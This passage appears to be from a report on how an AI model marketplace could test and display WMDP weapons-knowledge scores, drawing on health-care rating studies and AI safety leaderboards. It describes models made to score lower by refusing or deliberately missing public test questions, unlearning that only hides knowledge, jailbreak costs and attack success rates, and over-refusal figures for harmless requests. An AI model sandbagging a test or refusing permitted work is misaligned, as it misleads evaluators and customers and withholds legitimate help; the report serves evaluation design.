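That change is too small for most customers to care about. A vendor could lower its score much more by submitting a version that refuses more questions. But companies compete for first place on Chatbot Arena because it brings publicity and customers, and it is far from clear that a low WMDP score would bring either.

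### How to recognise a cosmetic improvement

WMDP's questions are public, so a vendor can train a model to refuse them or get them wrong. Secret questions are harder to target. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper about evaluators who hide some or all of their methods, warns that even Chatbot Arena, where users write their own questions, can favour models that have adapted to its popular formats and subjects. With a fully secret test, customers have to trust the tester, because nobody else can check the result.

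A marketplace could use both public and private questions, as WMDP did with its 122 unpublished biology questions. If Larch's biology score fell from 0.88 to 0.48 on the public questions but only from 0.86 to 0.82 on a similar private set, its vendor probably targeted the public questions. With 122 private questions, a four-point fall could easily be chance, but a real fall of forty points would still be visible.

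Who runs the test also matters. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI found that its earlier cards had reported refusal rates for English requests only, although the test covered six languages. SpaceXAI corrected four sets of results in the Grok 4.6 card within five days of publishing it. The company disclosed these mistakes itself, but a customer would have struggled to find them. An outside tester isn't necessarily neutral either, since Microsoft sells many of the models it ranks.

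The tester should also check the product that customers get. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena was the one available to the public. A marketplace could reduce this risk by buying access under an ordinary account and testing again whenever the vendor updates the model.

An ordinary account comes with the vendor's safeguards, however, so outside evaluators need the vendor's cooperation to test what the model knows without them. SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and says they confirmed its own cybersecurity findings. In a separate test with the normal safeguards on, the company found that the model complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline cybersecurity requests and refused none of the harmless ones.

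With separate tests, the $50,000 filter would no longer lower the knowledge score, so it would no longer earn Larch's vendor the $1.45 million. If the filter stopped real attacks, it would lower the attack success rate instead. To lower the knowledge score, the vendor would have to change the model itself, which would gain it $0.9 million if most readers see a high score as a warning. Unlearning may only hide the knowledge, so for a model with public weights, the tester should briefly retrain a copy on related text and see whether the score goes back up.

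## How could the score be shown so that customers read it correctly?

Even a carefully tested score does little good if customers read it backwards. Publishers of health-care ratings have tried out some solutions on readers.

### Advice from health-care ratings

AHRQ, the US health-care research agency, prefers that either high scores or low scores be better for every measure in a report. Where that isn't possible, its *Explaining Comparisons of Health Care Quality Scores* recommends stating beside the data whether to look for a high or a low score. Its example, which researchers tested on readers, advises people to look for a hospital with fewer deaths and explains that a shorter bar means a lower number. A marketplace could similarly write: "For a public chatbot, look for a lower score. A lower score means that the model knows less about weapons and cyberattacks."

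AHRQ also wants publishers to warn readers about small differences. Because people disagree about what counts as small, one of its suggestions is to state a number of points. For the plain mean of WMDP's three subjects, a rough figure comes from the number of questions in each. If two models both score about p, the gap has to be larger than this before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) × (1/1,273 + 1/408 + 1/1,987) / 9)

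The result is about 0.02 when p is 0.85 and nearly 0.03 when p is 0.50. For chemistry alone, which has only 408 questions, it is about 0.05 when p is 0.85. It would therefore be reasonable to tell customers in a note to ignore differences of less than three points in the combined score. A larger difference is probably real, but it may still not affect the danger in practice.

In *Making comparative performance information more comprehensible*, Damman, De Jong and colleagues (2015) tested ways of displaying ratings on 902 Dutch adults, almost half of whom had no more than primary education. Everyone looked at ratings of 20 invented nursing homes and picked the best three, then did the same with five homes. They randomly varied the format of the ratings, the number of measures (five or nine) and whether each home also had an overall score.

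| Format of the ratings | Picked the best three of 20 homes |
|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 84.3% |
| Words | 76.6% |
| Stars | 70.6% |
| Numbers | 62.0% |
| Bars | 54.2% |

Adding an overall score raised the success rate from 59.5% to 79.8%. Dots and words helped only when there was no overall score, probably because readers need just one clear sign of which homes are good. Showing five measures instead of nine made little difference by itself. People did better with five homes (80.2%) than with 20 (69.5%), but they always saw the list of 20 first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

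Higher ratings were always better in this experiment, so it can't show how well dots or words keep people from misreading which end of a scale is better. An overall score is also riskier with AI models, because it could combine things that customers need to see separately. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety tests and found that three factors explained most of the differences in their results: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single average would hide which of these a model was bad at.

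Professional readers also benefit from a better display. In *Evaluation of a new design solution*, Bernet, Flückiger and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Swiss hospital directors, quality managers and other health professionals one of two charts about falls and pressure sores, chosen at random. The existing chart put the worst hospitals at the top right, where readers tend to expect the best. The new design reversed the axis, used colours to mark hospitals as better than average, average or worse, and moved the statistical detail to a second screen. With the new design, 55.7% of participants correctly identified the good, average and poor hospitals, compared with 12.8% with the old one.

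Most of these people had taken part in the national survey behind the chart at least three times, so experience had not made the old version easy to read. But the designers changed several things at once, and people had to count 14 poor hospitals on the old chart and only ten on the new one, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reversed axis. People also read the new chart better without making better decisions. Only 45.3% of those shown the new design said, correctly, that an average hospital had no need to act, compared with 54.5% of those shown the old one.

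### Four models in five displays

Suppose a marketplace lists four models. Larch, Birch and Cedar have the same WMDP scores as before, and Aspen is a small, cheap model that does poorly on most tasks.

| Model | Quality index | WMDP accuracy | Attack success rate | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.3% | Private |
| Birch | 0.80 | 0.84 | 6% | Private |
| Cedar | 0.78 | 0.40 | 4% | Public |
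| Aspen | 0.35 | 0.28 | 22% | Public |

The marketplace could show the hazard information in any of these ways:

| Model | Accuracy, labelled "lower is better" | Flipped score, labelled "higher is better" | Band | Knowledge beside harmful requests answered | Separate page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 0.88 | 0.12 | High | 0.88 and 0.3% | Link only |
| Birch | 0.84 | 0.16 | Medium | 0.84 and 6% | Link only |
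| Cedar | 0.40 | 0.60 | Low | 0.40 and 4% | Link only |
| Aspen | 0.28 | 0.72 | Low | 0.28 and 22% | Link only |

### Accuracy with a direction label

Adding a label is the easiest change, and it should help customers who have never heard of WMDP and would otherwise assume that 0.88 is a good result. It won't help everyone. In the nursing-home interviews, about one judgement in ten was backwards despite a prominent label. The label should at least stay in view when the customer scrolls.

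The column also needs a better name than "accuracy". The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how a name can mislead. Its percentages give the chance that an attack will succeed on one attempt, and its list of tests carries the note "lower is better". But the tests have names like "Chemical Misuse Safeguards", and the summary for Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model released in November 2026, puts 5.7% directly after that name without repeating the note. Someone who saw only the summary might think the safeguards worked 5.7% of the time.

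"Weapons and cyberattack knowledge" would be a clearer name for the WMDP column. The marketplace could label it "Lower means less knowledge", which is true for every customer, whereas "Lower is better" may be wrong for a vaccine laboratory that wants a high score in biology. The marketplace could also add advice for particular uses, as in the chatbot example.

Larch is the least likely of the four models to give a retailer's shoppers dangerous answers, but even a clear label could lead the retailer to conclude that Larch will.

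### A flipped score

The marketplace could subtract accuracy from 1 so that the column runs in the same direction as the quality index. Customers could then look for high numbers in both columns, which should prevent most mistakes about whether a high or low score is better. Bernet and colleagues include a uniform direction among the design principles they draw from systematic reviews.

However, a flipped WMDP score is a poor measure of safety. Aspen gets the best score, 0.72, because it has little knowledge of any subject, even though it complies with 22% of harmful requests. Larch gets the worst score. If the marketplace labelled this column "safety", a retailer looking for a safe public chatbot could choose the model most likely to embarrass it. A customer who mistook high plain accuracy for safety would at least choose Larch.

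The top of the flipped scale is misleading too. Random guessing gives a flipped score of about 0.75. A model can't get far above that through ignorance, but it can by refusing to answer, if refusals count as wrong. A filter that refused 96% of the questions would then raise Larch's flipped score from 0.12 to about 0.96.

A marketplace could withhold the score whenever accuracy falls well below 0.25, but that would catch only the most extreme cases. A filter that refused half the questions would give Larch an accuracy of 0.44 and a flipped score of 0.56, which looks normal, so the marketplace would also have to publish the share of refused questions.

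*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, in which higher scores mean safer behaviour despite the name. The index also gives its 18 models letter grades from A+ to F−. In a survey of 21 people who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood the direction of the score, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. This is weak evidence that the direction was clear, because nobody checked whether they had understood it correctly. People in the nursing-home study also found displays easy to read while reading them backwards.

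The dashboard has a slider that sets how much a model's capability counts against it. If s is the safety score, c is capability and w is the position of the slider from 0 to 1, then:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose s is 100 minus the attack success rate and c is the quality index multiplied by 100. With the slider at 0, Larch scores 99.7 and Aspen 78. Aspen takes the lead once the slider passes about 0.16, and at 0.5 it wins by 71 to 42. Someone worried about what a thief could do with stolen weights might have good reason to move the slider far enough to put Aspen ahead, but a retailer choosing a chatbot would not. Emmerson and colleagues let users see how much the ranking depends on this choice, whereas a publisher who shows a single flipped score makes the choice for them.

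### Words and bands

Word labels are easy to read, and customers can't read them backwards if the wording is clear enough. "High weapons knowledge" would be better than "high knowledge", which might sound like praise. Sander and colleagues found that 72.5% of readers chose the hospital with the lowest mortality on German hospital report cards that marked a range of good quality without stating the direction, compared with 57.8% on the other cards. Other differences between the cards may explain part of the gap, as with direction labels.

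The best-known AI safety grades come from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association that runs AI benchmarks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain that they wanted a single top-level grade because people without technical training have to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I buy this system?" The test sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including weapons, and counts the answers that break its rules. It then compares the result with a reference based on the two best-scoring small open models:

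relative score = system's share of unsafe answers / reference's share of unsafe answers

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers if the reference gives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% unsafe answers | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Relative score of 0.5 or less | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 6% or more |

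Because the grades are relative, a system's grade can fall while its behaviour stays the same. In this example, a chatbot that gives 2.4% unsafe answers is graded Good, but it would be graded Fair if the reference improved to 1%. The margin of error for one system can also cover more than one grade.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024: four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large was Fair by itself but Good with a filter on its output, so the grade describes the product a customer gets, not just the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models got Good or Very Good grades in normal use but did worse under attack. All 39 models that MLCommons tested with jailbreaks did worse than they had without them, which a customer who saw only the word "Good" wouldn't know.

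These grades have a sensible ideal, a chatbot that gives no unsafe answers, but WMDP has no ideal score, and nobody has shown that the danger rises sharply at a particular score. The cutoffs in the invented table, 0.50 and 0.85, are arbitrary. They put Larch and Birch in different bands although their scores are only four points apart, and they put Birch in the same band as a model that scores 0.51. A vendor just above a cutoff would also get a better band by lowering its score by a point or two.

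The score expected from random guessing is the easiest cutoff to defend, but it wouldn't separate many models because nearly every capable model scores far above it. Even a score of 0.40 can come mostly from good guessing. A better threshold would need evidence that people who used models above it got much closer to making a weapon than people who used models below it.

### Knowledge beside safeguards

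If the marketplace shows the WMDP score beside the attack success rate, a customer can see that Larch has a high WMDP score but attacks on it rarely succeed, while Aspen has a low score and attacks on it often succeed. The customer then won't mistake hazardous knowledge for a sign of weak safeguards.

The drawback of showing two numbers is that customers have to weigh them, and the right weighting depends on the intended use. The attack success rate matters more to a retailer using a hosted service, while the knowledge score matters more to a company that wants to download a model and share it. The marketplace could ask customers how they plan to use the model and highlight the more relevant column. Otherwise, many people will probably look at whichever number they understand, or combine the two in a way that makes no sense.

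Scale AI's *Fortress* gives each model a score for risk and another for over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Lower is better for both. To measure risk, experts wrote harmful prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the model's response. Three AI models answer these questions. If most of them answer yes to two of five questions, the response has a harm score of 40%, and the risk score is the average over all the prompts. To measure over-refusal, *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject.

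| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24% |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

These models are old, but their scores show why the second column is useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score of the four, but it refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. In the newer ranking, the lowest risk score is 8.24, and Meta's Muse Spark scores 20.22. Scale AI also prints a margin of error beside each score and gives models with very close scores the same rank, so customers are less likely to read too much into small gaps. For example, models scoring between 12.40 and 13.72 share third place.

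The comparison site Artificial Analysis added a Safety Index on 1 December, which it introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common attack methods. Like Fortress, it measures a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, expresses the strength of safeguards in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a "universal jailbreak", meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. A higher cost means a safer model. The results from July 2026 vary enormously:

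| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

A gap between $58 and $14,000 is much easier to grasp than one between two accuracy scores. But in a marketplace, customers might mistake a column of dollar figures for prices and prefer the lower ones, so the column would need a name such as "cost to break the safeguards". The estimates assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little expertise, and a skilled attacker could probably spend less. All four companies have released newer models or versions since then, so the figures may no longer apply.

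FAR.AI also publishes a minimum standard, based on attacks that other developers' models already withstand. This standard is easier to justify than any cutoff on WMDP, because a vendor that falls short can't argue that defending against those attacks is impossible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI.

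### A separate page, or no public score

The marketplace could also take WMDP out of its comparison tables and put it on a separate page for each model. The page would give the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity scores, the share of refused questions, the test conditions and a paragraph on what the results mean. The marketplace wouldn't rank models by these scores or let customers sort by them. Hurried customers wouldn't see the scores while comparing models, so they would no longer mistake them for another measure of quality.

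Most customers would never see a score placed on a separate page for each model. AHRQ's *Your Project Checklist* (2018) recommends layers of detail for online reports, but it also says that ranking is the best way to help people see differences, and a marketplace that avoids ranking loses that benefit. Compliance officers and researchers would have to compare the pages one by one. Some customers might also assume that a marketplace wouldn't sell a model with a worrying score, or that a score so hard to find can't be important.

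A marketplace could give the scores only to outside evaluators and regulators, who are better able than customers to interpret a WMDP result. They could also receive details that would be unwise to publish, such as which safeguards failed. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to test them and reduce serious risks, as Emmerson and colleagues explain, so regulators can use this kind of evidence whether or not customers see it.

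The argument for publishing results is that outsiders can check them and put pressure on vendors. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) consider public, standardised safety results vital to understanding the risks of language models. They criticise the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, for reporting tests of five unnamed models. Customers can't use anonymous results, and vendors have no reason to be embarrassed by them. Wisconsin's low-rated hospitals responded more to public ratings than to private ones.

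Secrecy also wouldn't keep WMDP scores from a determined attacker, who could run the public test. The case for withholding is stronger for information that an attacker couldn't easily reproduce. For example, FAR.AI names the models with weak safeguards but keeps some of its attacks secret. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps its test questions private.

MLCommons did the reverse with its draft jailbreak test, publishing the results in *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* without naming the models. The main reason seems to be that the test is unfinished, because MLCommons leaves out model names for all benchmarks still in development. That is a sensible precaution when a mistake could unfairly damage a vendor, but it doesn't justify keeping a finished test's results anonymous forever.

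For hosted models, it is probably most useful to show safeguards and over-refusal in the main table and WMDP on the separate page. For models that anyone can download, the knowledge score belongs in the main table, with a clear name and a clear indication of whether a higher score is better or worse. This judgement is based on indirect evidence, and a marketplace could test it fairly cheaply.

### A test that a marketplace could run

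The marketplace would invite people who choose models, including developers, compliance officers and government buyers, and randomly assign each person to one display. Five groups would each see one of the five displays above. A sixth, as a baseline, would see the score labelled "accuracy", with no indication of whether higher or lower is better. A seventh would see no hazard information. The models should have invented names, so that nobody relies on a company's reputation.

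Every participant would do tasks based on customers' real projects, such as choosing a hosted model for a shop's public chatbot and a downloadable one for a hospital. Each task needs a budget and a minimum level of quality, or people could choose the safest model without giving anything up. Before the test, a panel of experts would decide which model is safest for each task among those that meet its requirements. The list for the hospital should include a good downloadable model with a high WMDP score, to catch people who think a higher score means a safer model.

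| Question, in this order | What the marketplace learns |
|---|---|
| Which model would you buy? | Whether the display changes choices, compared with the group that saw no hazard information |
| Which model is safest for this project? | Whether buyers can find the safer model |
| Which model knows the most about weapons? | Whether they have the direction right |
| What does Larch's score mean? | Whether they confuse knowledge with refusals or general quality |

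The buying question has to come first, because the others would draw attention to safety. A change in choices isn't necessarily an improvement. If the flipped score led more retailers to buy Aspen, the display would have made their choices worse. A retailer who understands the score and still buys Birch for its quality hasn't made a mistake.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p and q:

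people per group = 7.84 × (p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)) / (p − q)²

Detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% would take about 196 people per group, or roughly 1,400 across seven groups. About a third of the people Bernet and colleagues invited completed their survey. At that rate, the marketplace would need to invite around 4,200 customers, which a large marketplace could manage. Detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% would take more than twice as many people.

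The displays should differ in as few ways as possible. For instance, plain accuracy should have the same name, layout and order of models with and without the direction label, so that any difference in results comes from the label. The marketplace should also report results separately for people who had already heard of WMDP, since they may do well with any display. It could ask everyone again two weeks later what the score meant, because many companies compare models long before they sign a contract.
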